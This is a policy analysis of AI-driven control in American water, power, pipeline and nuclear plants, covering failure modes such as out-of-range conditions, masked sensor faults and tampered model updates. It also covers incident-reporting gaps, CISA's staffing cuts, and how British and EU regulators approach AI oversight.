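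Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned electric utility, is moving to AI-driven forecasting with Google, Utility Dive reports. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the Energy Department is paying for tools that would help manage the grid and support its operators in real time. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a federal laboratory, is developing a control-room assistant that runs on the utility's own computers. A reason for this design, according to NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), is that NERC's security standards currently allow no cloud service. *Control Room of the Future*, by NLR's Choi, lists guiding operators and taking over repetitive tasks among the jobs for such a system.

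Closed loops have a longer history inside power plants. In the 2000s, a federally funded project let neural networks adjust combustion at the Baldwin coal plant in Illinois. Software also schedules many batteries with little human involvement, although it is unclear how much of that software learns from data. The public evidence is thinnest for pipelines. Companies use machine learning to look for leaks and corrosion, but no public account seems to document a learned model that sets pump speeds on an American pipeline by itself.

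These counts could miss AI that is built into other equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and agencies from seven countries, notes that some newer programmable logic controllers can run small, pre-trained models and that vendors increasingly build AI into their devices. A utility that replaces a broken controller may get an AI model it didn't ask for.

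Closed-loop AI is therefore rare or poorly documented in all three industries, and most of the danger will come in the next few years. Carollo's disinfection project is due to last 24 months.

### Conditions outside the training data

A model learns from a plant's past conditions. A team working with a full-scale plant in Georgia trained one to predict how much chlorine would remain in the water after treatment. The final model accounted for about 94 percent of the variation in the measurements, according to *Development of gradient boosting-assisted machine learning data-driven model*. But the data covered a single year, and the team warned that such models can rely on correlations with no physical basis, as Water Online (2023) reported.

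The team used gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts conditions into ranges, so the prediction levels off once conditions go beyond the extremes in the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dirtiest water in the training year used up 2 milligrams of chlorine per liter (mg/L). If a flood then brings water that uses up 3 mg/L, the model still predicts about 2. A controller set to leave 1 mg/L in the water therefore doses 3, and the water uses up all of it.

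An ordinary feedback loop would limit the damage, because the chlorine sensor would read close to zero and the PLC would raise the dose or sound an alarm. The model's mistake becomes dangerous if the plant has removed that loop, or if the water reaches customers before the correction takes effect.

*Full-Scale Development and Piloting of a Hybrid Digital Twin*, by Johnson, Yang and colleagues, reports how accurate one such model was in tests at a wastewater plant in Durham, Oregon. It combines machine learning with equations for the treatment process, and estimates phosphate in the wastewater so that staff can choose how much alum, a chemical that removes phosphorus, to add. The researchers replayed data from January 2023 to February 2024 and gave the model only what it would have had at each moment.

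The researchers wanted errors in the phosphate predictions to stay consistently within 20 percent. Estimates of current levels were off by 18 percent on average, and forecasts for the next 24 hours by 22 percent. The spread of the errors was about as large as their average, so many individual estimates missed the target by a wide margin. The researchers still thought the estimates of current levels were probably good enough for real-time control.

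They had also designed a check that compares the estimates with measurements and raises an alarm when the gap is abnormally large. The check would have raised an alarm in October and November 2023, but it was not yet running live. None of this endangered the river, because the system only recommends settings, which staff at Durham enter by hand, partly for cybersecurity, and can reject. If the system had controlled the equipment directly, the plant would have needed that alarm and an automatic return to its old controls.

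### A chlorine sensor that reads too high

A false reading is harder to catch than an unusual flood because the controller's response masks it. Suppose a plant treats river water and targets 1.0 mg/L of remaining chlorine in the water it sends to the town. The water uses up 1.5 mg/L before reaching the sensor, so the controller doses 2.5 mg/L. Then a fault makes the sensor read 0.9 mg/L too high.

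At first the reading jumps to 1.9. The controller cuts the dose until the reading returns to 1.0, but the true level is then 0.1, half the federal minimum of 0.2 mg/L. The table traces the fault, and its last column shows the results with an added rule that the dose may not fall below 2.0 unless a person approves it.

| mg/L of chlorine | Sensor works | Sensor reads 0.9 too high | Same fault, minimum dose of 2.0 |
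|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Used up by the water | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Truly left | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sensor reading | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

An alarm set to sound below 0.5 stays silent because the reading never drops. If the fault develops slowly, the controller lowers the dose a little at a time and the reading barely moves from 1.0, so operators watching the screen see a plant that appears to be working normally.

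The minimum dose keeps the water above the legal limit and stops the controller from masking the fault. The reading stays at 1.4, so an alarm for high readings would prompt someone to check. A second sensor would expose the fault even faster by reading 0.1 while the first read 1.0.

Neither protection is complete. If muddier water used up 1.9 mg/L of chlorine, a dose of 2.0 would leave only 0.1, and the faulty sensor would again read exactly 1.0, so the minimum has to rise as the water gets dirtier. Two sensors of the same kind can also share a fault. For example, oxidized manganese makes one common chlorine test read too high, and some plants use that chemistry in both the automatic instrument and the kit staff use to check it.

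### What a learned model adds to an old fault

An ordinary controller would make the same mistake, so the skeptics are right that this hazard is older than AI. A learned model could even help by flagging a dose of 1.6 mg/L as odd, if it had learned that such water usually needs about 2.5 mg/L. Johnson and colleagues propose using software estimates to check physical sensors in this way.

But the model can also make the fault harder to see. The dose in the example fell by 36 percent. If an engineer had chosen the settings, an experienced operator might wonder why the chlorine tank was lasting so long. At a plant that had just bought AI to save chemicals, the drop would look like the savings the vendor had promised, only slightly larger.

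A model that keeps learning may go on recommending low doses even after the sensor is replaced, because it has learned from weeks of false readings that a dose of 1.6 leaves 1.0 mg/L in the water. This may continue until the model has enough correct data to outweigh the bad. To correct it sooner, the operator would have to know about the problem and restore a version of the model from before the fault.

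### An objective that rewards the smallest dose

Engineers must give a control model a goal, and the most common one in these projects is to use less of a resource. The first goal of a 2024 competition entry for a Virginia sanitation district, published by the Water Research Foundation, was to minimize the chlorine compound a plant uses while keeping a satisfactory amount in the water. This goal is sensible because chlorine costs money and too much of it creates unwanted byproducts, but a model that achieves it well will move the plant toward its legal limit.

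Plants usually stay far from that limit on purpose. For some recycled water, California requires the disinfectant concentration in mg/L multiplied by the minutes of contact to be at least 450, so 5 mg/L for 90 minutes would be just enough. According to Carollo Engineers, the Pomona plant has typically stayed well above 450. The project will test whether a model that anticipates changes in the water can safely reduce the excess disinfection. The company expects this to save $80,000 a year at the demonstration plant.

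The excess also protects against faults that nobody has noticed. In the drinking water example, a target of 1.0 mg/L allows the sensor to read up to 0.8 too high before the water breaks the rule. If a model lowered the target to 0.4, an error of just over 0.2 would put the water in violation.

Normal variation also matters more near the limit. Suppose the true level varies around its target with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a target of 1.0, it would practically never fall below 0.2, but with a target of 0.4, it would do so about 2.3 percent of the time, or 33 minutes a day. Federal rules allow dips of up to four hours, so the plant could still count as compliant, and the savings would appear to have no downside.

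Carollo's team plans to guard against such problems by introducing the model in two stages. It will first run in "shadow mode", recommending doses without controlling anything, while engineers compare its recommendations with the doses the plant used. It will then control the dose under operators' supervision. A small utility that bought a finished product might skip the shadow stage, which no federal rule specifically requires.

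### Tampering and bad updates

Without a learned model, an attacker who wants to cause a low chlorine dose has to change a setting, which an operator may notice, as one did in Oldsmar. With a learned model, someone who can edit the plant's historical data could make it look as though muddy water needs less chlorine, then wait for the model to be retrained. Someone inside the vendor's network could also alter the model before the vendor sends it out. In both cases the settings people entered stay the same, and the doses are too low only when the river is muddy.

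The 2025 guidance lists manipulated data and models among the risks of AI in operational technology, along with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. There seems to be no public record of either kind of attack on an AI control system in an American plant. An attacker who can already reach an exposed controller has little reason to try these more difficult methods.

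A vendor can cause similar harm by accident. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a software estimate could automatically correct a poor sensor's readings or temporarily replace the sensor. If 200 plants used such a product and an update added 0.9 mg/L to every chlorine reading, all 200 would have the fault in the table on the same day, and their screens would show nothing wrong.

Suppose each plant tests a sample by hand every five days, with the tests spread evenly across plants. Some plant in the country then runs a test every 36 minutes, so the first operator discovers the problem almost at once. If that operator fixes only their own plant, the others find out on their own after an average of two and a half days, and the plants produce about 500 plant-days of badly disinfected water. If the operator calls the vendor and the vendor reverses the update everywhere within four hours, the total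 is about 38 plant-days.

Most of the harm in this example occurs because no one warns the other utilities. The guidance advises operators to seek contracts that require the vendor to disclose any sign that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A small utility has little power to negotiate such a contract, and federal drinking water law doesn't require the vendor to warn other utilities.

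### When operators lose the skill to take over

Every protection described so far depends on someone being able to step in. The agencies warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety problems that the AI misses. NERC has also studied this in a white paper that covers preparing control room operators to work alongside AI, according to the American Public Power Association.

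Experienced operators can lose the skill, as can the new staff who replace them. As the model's recommended doses keep proving right, operators check them more quickly and then stop checking them. When the model fails, they have to run the plant while looking for the cause.

False alarms make this worse. If a monitoring program checks a plant every hour and wrongly raises an alarm in 1 percent of checks, it will raise about 88 false alarms a year. If the plant has one real fault a year and the program catches it, an operator who dismisses every alarm will be right 88 times out of 89. The agencies therefore advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems.

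There appear to be no good numbers on how fast operators at American water or power plants lose their skills when they work with AI. The guidance recommends training people to check AI against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses. The staff who kept water flowing in Minnesota in July had that kind of knowledge.

### Who would find the chlorine fault

The operator of the plant with the faulty sensor is the first person who could notice the problem. Federal rules require plants that measure chlorine continuously to check the instrument against a hand sample at least every five days, unless the state has approved another method. An operator who does this properly will see 0.1 on the test kit and 1.0 on the screen. But a sudden fault could last almost five days before this check reveals it, far longer than the four hours that the rules allow.

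A slow fault would probably do less harm. If the sensor drifted by 0.1 mg/L a day, a hand test on the fifth day would show a true level of 0.5 mg/L, three days before it fell to the legal minimum.

Some villages are better protected against this fault than cities. Systems serving 3,300 people or fewer may take one to four hand samples a day, depending on their size, instead of measuring continuously. A village that takes hand samples would find the fault within about a day, whatever its controller's sensor was reading. It would lose that advantage if it bought a continuous instrument along with its AI system and stopped the daily samples.

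Utilities also test water from taps around town for bacteria, and measure the chlorine at the same time. A city of 50,000 takes about 50 of these samples a month, so one should reveal the problem within days. In a town of 2,000, which takes only two a month, that could take weeks.

The state would not learn of the fault from the plant's routine reports. The plant records its lowest chlorine reading each day and sends the figures to the state after the month ends. In this case they would all be close to 1.0, so the official record would show full compliance even on days when the water did not meet the rule. A state inspector visits about once every three years and would see the fault only if it was happening during the visit.

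Once the operator knows that chlorine fell below 0.2 mg/L, the utility must tell the state by the end of the next business day, and must report whether the chlorine was back above that level within four hours. If it wasn't, the utility must also notify its customers, normally within 30 days.

People might not learn that AI was involved, because the required notice covers the chlorine level and how long it stayed low but doesn't have to mention the control software. A careful state engineer might ask why the dose fell by a third, and the utility might correctly blame the sensor. The vendor's other customers would hear nothing, and a federal official who later tried to count AI failures in water plants would find this one recorded as an ordinary treatment violation.

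The skeptics' argument therefore holds for detecting harm, if operators make their checks. It is much weaker for finding the cause, which regulators need to know to prevent the same fault at other plants.

### The same kind of fault in a reactor and on the grid

A reactor's most important safety measurements usually come from several independent sensors, often four. Control room staff typically compare the readings every 12 hours, so they would notice within a shift if a sensor was far off. The safety system acts only when enough sensors agree, so one false reading neither shuts down the reactor nor prevents a needed shutdown.

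A single bad sensor would usually be too minor to report to the NRC, but the plant would still enter it in its own records of problems and repairs, which the NRC's resident inspectors can read. For more serious events, the owner has to call the NRC within hours and generally send a written report within 60 days, including the known cause of each failure. If a learned model had contributed, the owner should say so in that report. Separate rules require suppliers to report serious defects in safety equipment, which is how other owners would find out about them.

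AI could weaken this arrangement if one learned model processed the signals from all four sensors, because an error in the model would affect all four. The NRC already requires owners to analyze digital safety equipment for such shared failures.

Grid operators have a different check, a program called a state estimator, which compares thousands of measurements of voltage and power with the physical laws that relate them and flags the measurements that don't fit. A single faulty meter tends to show up quickly, but an attacker who knows the network well can get around the check by falsifying several readings so that they agree.

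The estimator doesn't check every input an AI tool might use. Some utilities use weather data to estimate how much power a line can carry, since wind cools the wires. Suppose a wind sensor reads too high, so the tool overestimates the limit and an operator following its advice overloads the line. The line heats up, sags into a tree and disconnects. The estimator doesn't flag the error because it checks voltage and power readings, which are all correct.

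NERC's standards require the owners of major lines to report outages caused by trees, and larger disturbances must be reported faster, to NERC and the Energy Department. Regulators would therefore hear about the outage sooner and more reliably than about low chlorine in a small town. But the report might list a tree as the cause, and whether it also mentioned the AI tool would depend on how far the engineers investigated.

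The accident form that PHMSA, the pipeline regulator, uses for fuel pipelines already includes questions about whether the computerized control system was working and whether its information helped to detect the accident. Adding a similar question about learned models to each sector's existing forms would give regulators their first usable count of accidents involving these models, at almost no cost.

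### Federal reports cover attacks and leave out mistakes

The main federal law on incident reporting, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), will not provide that count. It requires CISA to write a rule for companies across the sectors. CISA proposed one in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there in November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

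Once CISA's rule takes effect, covered organizations will have 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Many commenters wanted the proposal to cover less. According to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026), CISA gathered more views at public meetings in June, which may hint at how it will settle the main disputes. The 2024 proposal would have covered water systems serving more than 3,300 people, but the law exempts state and local bodies, which run most of the large systems, from its enforcement powers.

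Federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, as do pipeline companies under the TSA's directives and grid companies under NERC's standards. Mascellino writes that for now only the agencies have to, which is true in general but leaves out these two industries.

The utility would probably not have to file any of these reports about the faulty chlorine sensor. CIRCIA covers events that endanger a computer system or its data "without lawful authority", which describes an intruder rather than a utility's own badly performing software. On CISA's new reporting form, released on November 9, the filer indicates whether an incident involved malware, hacking, an insider or someone tricking the staff. The form is a good way to learn about attacks, including attacks on AI control systems, but a bad decision that a model made by itself would not fit any of those categories.

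An operator often can't tell at first whether a failure is accidental or caused by tampering, which is a reason to collect reports of both. If ten plants reported unexplained low doses in one week, CISA might discover a tampered update that no single plant would have recognized.

### Voluntary guidance on AI in plants

The agencies' guidance of December 3, 2025, would prevent most of the failures described here if operators followed it. CISA and its Australian counterpart led the work, with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise operators to:

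- use AI only where an established tool wouldn't do the job
- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved
- test it away from the live plant first
- keep a list of AI components and log what goes into and out of them
- set limits on its behavior, and return to ordinary automation or manual control when it exceeds them

They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system but the system has no permanent connection back into the plant. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

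The guidance's advice about limits and alternative sensors would have been enough for the chlorine plant, but its worked example is weaker. In it, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk discussed is replacing equipment too early. The example omits the more dangerous error, in which the model misses a failing generator and staff therefore skip an inspection.

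The agencies state that all actions under the document are voluntary. They also acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, so an operator who wants to meet a recognized standard for AI in a plant has few options.

The DHS framework of November 2024 is also voluntary, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* adds that the duties of the framework's five groups fall into five areas, such as securing computers and deploying AI safely. Assigning responsibilities in advance is useful because a utility, its vendor and a cloud company could otherwise each assume someone else was testing the model.

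Voluntary guidance can still have some force. A court might treat it as evidence of what a careful operator would have done, and a large utility can write it into its contracts. The companies named as contributors to the 2025 document are the oil company BP and five technology and security firms. Much of the advice assumes a staff as large as theirs. A water plant with one operator won't build a copy of its controls for testing or hire people to attack its AI system, but it could set a minimum dose, keep the old controller ready and keep testing the water by hand.

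## Whether a central body could supply the missing expertise

Some AI oversight work only has to be done once. If a vendor's faulty update made 200 water plants misread their chlorine levels, one specialist could find the error for all of them. But people would still have to check the water at each plant, and someone would need the legal power to make a reluctant operator switch the product off. A central body could be good at finding such errors and still be as short of inspectors and legal powers as the agencies it was meant to help.

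The United States already has a body, CISA, that works across every sector. Britain relies on cooperation between its existing regulators, and the European Union has written one set of rules for its member countries to enforce.

### CISA was short of specialists before the cuts

For a March 2024 review of CISA's help with operational technology, CISA officials told GAO that their threat hunting and incident response service had four federal employees and five contractors for this work. They said this was too few to respond to significant attacks in several places at once. CISA had other staff with such skills, since it offered 13 products and services for operational technology, but these nine were the ones who would help during an attack.

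CISA could not meet demand. The Stack, citing the same review, reports that CISA carried out 125 of the 572 operational technology reviews organizations requested between 2019 and May 2023, about 22 percent.

Twelve of the 13 outside organizations that GAO consulted gave examples of good experiences with the help they received, although seven also had complaints. One said that more than a year often passed between someone reporting a software flaw to CISA and the public hearing about it.

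CISA also had trouble working with other agencies. The auditors checked how it coordinated with seven of them, including the TSA and PHMSA, against five good practices, such as making clear who is responsible for what. CISA had not fully followed any of the five. CISA and PHMSA had no process for passing information about threats to pipeline operators.

CISA hired several specialists in 2024 and planned to work out by September 2025 how many it needed. GAO still lists all four of its recommendations as open. CISA had these problems with a budget of about $3 billion a year, so a large central agency can still have very few people who understand the equipment in a plant.

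### A cut that reached every sector

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 by the following summer, according to MeriTalk. In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, put the number at about 2,200, according to The Record's *DHS chief signals efforts to reshape CISA*. The agency had therefore lost between 28 and 33 percent of its staff.

Officials disagree about why CISA lost so many employees. Mullin blamed the 76-day DHS shutdown that ended on April 30, 2026, for the loss of more than 1,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mullin warns of challenges with DHS restart after thousands quit during shutdown* (2026). But a letter from House Democrats, published by the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026), cites press reports that nearly 1,000 had left by the middle of 2025. The earlier date fits better with a memo from November 2025, months before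 the shutdown, in which CISA's acting director told staff that about 40 percent of posts in key areas were vacant, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The administration asked Congress to cut $495 million from CISA's budget, and Congress cut about $300 million (McKay, 2026, *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). For fiscal year 2027, the White House has proposed about $2.49 billion, which McKay says is $386 million below the 2025 level. The Record describes the same proposal as a cut of more than $700 million, probably because it uses a different baseline.

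CISA is also trying to hire. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported in September that about 250 people had tentative offers. Mullin wants roughly 2,800 employees and says CISA may have up to 3,400. Yet the 2027 budget would cut nearly 900 posts. If those came out of the 3,400, about 2,500 would remain, fewer than Mullin wants.

These cuts reduced the help available to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, because CISA is the lead agency for eight of them and advises the rest. A supporter of central oversight could fairly say that the cuts were a political choice and are not evidence against the design, but the design determined how far the damage spread. The NRC is harder to weaken in this way because it is funded mostly by industry fees. A new central body for AI would need similar protection, such as fees on AI vendors or several years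 of funding at a time.

### What CISA still delivered during the water attacks

CISA kept publishing warnings throughout 2026. The April warning about Iranian hackers, issued with the EPA and other agencies, came out in the middle of the shutdown. On July 22, FBI and CISA (2026) added new technical traces of the attackers that utilities could search for on their networks.

CISA (2026) sent a specific and useful alert on July 30, after pumps had begun to fail. The agency explained that attackers were changing passwords to lock operators out and altering controllers' network addresses to cut them off. It advised utilities to keep a clean copy of each controller's program, and warned that even well-run utilities might have unrecorded cellular modems that a contractor had installed. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CISA followed up on August 21 with instructions for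 finding exposed equipment.

Warnings like these suit a central agency because writing one takes about as much work whether ten utilities read it or 50,000. Visits take more staff time with each utility added. Four two-person teams spending three days at each of the 100 or so systems that attackers targeted in July would have needed 75 working days, and CISA's nine responders in 2024 would have been just enough to fill those teams.

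During the shutdown, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that "constrained incident response capacity" and weaker coordination with industry were creating openings for adversaries, according to The Record.

The July alert told utilities that needed more help to contact the EPA or their regional CISA office. Less than four weeks later, a CISA manager told regional staff to stop six kinds of free assessment, Cybersecurity Dive reports. In each assessment, an adviser met with an operator to ask about topics such as ransomware or outside suppliers, then used CISA's software to write a report with recommendations.

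CISA defended the change as a way to reduce duplication and pointed operators to a questionnaire that it said had the same objectives. The six assessments all relied on interviews, so they may well have overlapped somewhat. But Jeff Greene, who used to run CISA's cybersecurity division, said the questionnaire shows an organization where to focus, while the assessments measure how well it is doing. An adviser can also ask follow-up questions. For example, an operator who ticks "no" next to "remote access" may remember the contractor's modem when the adviser asks how the contractor checks the pump on weekends.

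Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, doubted that anyone else could provide such assessments at a price these operators could afford. CISA had already lost other ways of reaching them. Cybersecurity Dive reported in early 2026 that the administration had closed a council where companies and officials discussed sensitive matters and had stopped funding a center that shared warnings with state and local governments.

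The effect on plants is still unclear, which is partly why the House Democrats asked GAO in August to study it. CISA began a yearlong review of its services in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). Its nominated director, Michael LoSapio, promised senators an analysis of its gaps (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director for almost two years.

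### Britain's regulators cooperate where they are already strong

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and none is dedicated to it. On February 4, 2026, three of them gave evidence to a parliamentary committee on human rights. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, called a lack of resources the greatest hurdle to regulating AI. Her commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said was equivalent to a 35 percent cut.

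The British commission's witnesses thought that discrimination law already covered most of the harms in question, but that the commission lacked the capacity to enforce it. The EPA's main problem with water cybersecurity, by contrast, is that it lacks the legal power to act. More money or a pool of specialists would therefore help the commission more than the EPA.

Some committee members were interested in a dedicated AI regulator, and one compared it to the regulator for medicines. The witnesses preferred a body to coordinate existing regulators, arguing that AI has too many uses for one agency to understand them all. They had an interest in saying so, since a new regulator might take some of their work. None of the three regulates power or water, so the hearing is only indirect evidence about AI in plants.

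The four regulators responsible for competition, communications, data protection and financial services already cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), set up in 2020. They form joint teams to study a technology, compare how their rules apply to it and try to settle conflicts. In October 2025 the forum began a series of discussions with companies about AI agents, which can take several actions in a row with little human direction.

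The first lesson DRCF (2026) drew from its meetings with companies and call for written views was "Speed is outpacing assurance". Agents act and change faster than current procedures can review them. The forum suggested releasing new abilities in steps and monitoring them in real time. Given its sources, the lesson is not a measured result, and much of the discussion concerned consumers and offices. The mismatch could be worse in water plants, where outside assessments may be years apart.

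The companies also asked regulators to set duties according to how much autonomy a system has, an approach similar to the NRC's tentative scale. Two groups of regulators that have little to do with each other have arrived at much the same idea, and a shared body could have spared one of them the work of developing it.

No energy, water or nuclear regulator belongs to the forum. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, a law firm's review of ten regulators, reports that the competition authority, which is a member, has a data and technology unit of 80 people, while other regulators have too little money and technical expertise to deal with AI "in a meaningful way". So far, the forum has mostly connected agencies that already had experts.

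Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity companies, considers its existing rules suitable for AI. It added guidance in May 2025 on how companies should oversee AI, identify its risks and make sure their staff are competent. It also holds regular sessions where companies can discuss how the rules apply to a real or hypothetical use of AI, and in July 2025 it began consulting on a digital space for testing AI systems. By early 2026 it had taken no enforcement action over AI.

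Bird & Bird's review includes no water regulator. Ofwat, which oversees water companies' prices and performance in England and Wales, has funded AI projects through its innovation competitions. Neither Ofwat nor the Drinking Water Inspectorate, which checks water quality, seems to have published guidance on AI like Ofgem's. Britain's nuclear regulator wrote principles for AI with the NRC in 2024. The order is roughly the same as in the United States, with nuclear power ahead, electricity in the middle and water behind, even though Britain has far fewer water companies to oversee.

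### Europe has common rules and 27 sets of enforcers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to a common minimum than anything in American law. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not mention gasoline pipelines like Colonial's, and "supplying water" would not normally include treating sewage.

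As adopted, the Act defined a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. An AI system that chose the chlorine dose would seem to qualify, because a bad dose can make people ill. But an explanatory passage in the Act describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure or the people around it but are not needed for it to function. It gives monitoring water pressure as an example. A vendor could argue that a dosing model is necessary to run the plant and is therefore not a safety component. That would be a strange result, because the rules for safety components would then not cover the models that plants depend on most.

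If the model did count as high-risk, its provider, usually the vendor, would have several duties before selling it:

- identify the risks in normal use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them
- make sure that the training data suit the intended use
- document the design and build in automatic records of what the system does
- design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it
- show that it is accurate, reliable and secure enough for its purpose

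For this kind of infrastructure, the provider normally checks its own compliance, and no outside laboratory has to confirm it. The provider then registers the system with national authorities and monitors how it performs in use.

The water company, which the Act calls a deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and keep its records for at least six months. If the system appears dangerous, the company must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

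These duties would fill a gap in American law. A provider that learned an update had distorted plants' chlorine readings would have to correct the system and inform its customers. Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A model's mistake can count as a serious incident even if no attacker was involved. But low chlorine might not count if an operator corrected it before anyone became seriously ill, so the authorities could still not learn of the near misses that would help them most.

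Each EU country names its own authorities to enforce the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Act requires countries to give these authorities enough money and enough permanent staff who thoroughly understand AI and health and safety risks. Countries must report to the European Commission on these resources every two years. This duty does not itself create more specialists, but American law places no such general duty on Congress or the states.

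Countries have organized enforcement differently. Spain set up a new agency for AI, Italy gave the main enforcement role to its national cybersecurity agency, and Ireland divided the work among more than a dozen existing regulators. These approaches roughly match the options Americans are debating. Comparing them could show which works best, but not for a few years, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

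The EU's rules for AI in infrastructure were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The Commission's reasons for proposing the delay included late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Governments had failed to name many of these authorities by the August 2025 deadline. The EU had the legal authority to regulate these systems before it had the capacity to do so. Systems already on the market when the rules start will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly, so the delay also gives vendors more time to sell products that the rules won't initially cover.

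National authorities probably differ in capacity at least as much as American agencies do. Luxembourg has fewer than 700,000 people and Germany more than 80 million, yet both must judge the same kinds of systems. There seems to be no published comparison of how many people in each country could test a model that controls a plant. But every national authority will enforce the same law, while American agencies' powers differ by sector.

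### A pool of specialists to lend

Regulators could also keep their powers and share specialists. The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), commissioned by the British government, examined this option through interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors. It found that many regulators were at an early stage with AI, and that all were short of some combination of skills, money, leadership and coordination. They struggled to hire and keep specialists. Interviewees wanted common terms for AI, a map of which regulator is responsible for which uses, and shared training.

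The institute proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub. It would study how regulated companies use AI, look for gaps in the rules, train regulators' staff, build shared tools, and arrange for agencies to share people and equipment. Regulators would join voluntarily but with strong incentives, and would keep their own legal duties. The hub would sit in a politically independent institution already recognized as a center of AI expertise.

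The Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, fits that description very well, so it was recommending a hub it might have hosted. The interviews are good evidence that regulators felt the same shortages and wanted help, but much weaker evidence that a hub would work, because few regulators would turn down extra experts paid for by someone else.

The summary of the study does not include a cost for the hub, but an example shows how sharing specialists could save money. Suppose each of ten agencies has a one in five chance each month of a case that would occupy an AI specialist for the whole month. If each agency hired its own specialist at $250,000 a year, the ten would cost $2.5 million a year, and on average eight of them would have no case. A shared pool of four would cost $1 million a year and could handle every case in about 97 percent of months.

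The calculation depends on the agencies needing help at different times. If one vendor's update caused trouble in all ten sectors in the same month, four specialists would face ten requests. They might still manage the analysis, because one investigation of the update would serve every sector, but they could not visit plants in all ten.

A voluntary pool might also serve the agencies that need it least. The NRC already has AI expertise and would know what to ask for, while a state drinking water office with none might never realize it needed help. The pool could reserve part of its time for agencies with the fewest specialists, or send them someone without waiting for a request.

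The hub does not seem to exist. In 2024 the British government instead promised £10 million to help regulators build their own AI skills. If 13 regulators shared it equally, each would get about £770,000, enough to pay a few specialists for a couple of years.

Partial versions of such a body already exist. The national laboratories that helped the NRC analyze machine-learning monitoring also work for other federal agencies, so in some ways they are already a shared pool of expertise, and the EPA could use them if it had the money. The EU's AI Act provides for a panel of independent experts whom national authorities can call on, possibly for a fee, and for testing centers to give technical advice. The Commission planned for up to 60 experts on the panel, but their main subject is general-purpose AI models, and they may know nothing about infrastructure tasks such as disinfecting river water.

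Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* compares several ways for regulators to bring in outside knowledge, including staff exchanges, expert panels and supervised trials of new products. But understaffed regulators rely more on the companies they oversee for information, and temporary help can deepen that reliance if the regulator's own staff learn nothing from it. As an extreme case of such reliance, von Knebel describes how Boeing won the right to certify much of its own work before the two 737 MAX crashes.

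Many people who understand AI in plants work for the companies that sell it, so a pool would have to recruit some of them. The evidence is mixed on whether this makes regulators too friendly to those companies. According to von Knebel, commissioners who later went to work in industry tended to favor industry more during their last year in office, but some studies have found that companies prefer to hire the tougher regulators. A pool could bar its specialists from cases involving recent employers and publish its test results so outsiders could check them.

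### What agencies can borrow, and what they can't

Technical knowledge of AI is the easiest expertise for a central body to share. A specialist who knows how models fail outside their training data could help the EPA one month and PHMSA the next. Knowledge of the physical systems is harder to transfer between agencies, so the specialist would need to work with a water engineer at the EPA and a pipeline engineer at PHMSA. Each agency also needs at least one permanent employee who can tell when to ask the central body for help and whether its advice makes sense.

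A central laboratory could do much of the testing. It could test how a popular dosing product responds to a simulated flood, a chlorine sensor that reads too high and a corrupted update, then share the results with every state so that none would have to build its own test plant. But rivers, pipes and sensors differ, so each utility would still need to run the model in shadow mode before letting it control anything. A mistake in the central test would also mislead every state, much as the gaps in CISA's risk assessment template did.

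Information benefits most from being shared, because it may take an office that sees reports from several sectors to recognize a faulty product. But few utilities will report that a model recommended a bad chemical dose unless a rule requires them to.

A shared pool of specialists cannot give regulators legal authority. If a specialist from the pool found that a wastewater plant's model was unsafe, the EPA would still lack clear authority to make the plant test the model before something went wrong. Congress would have to pass a law to give that power to the EPA, the states or a central office like those proposed in some current bills.

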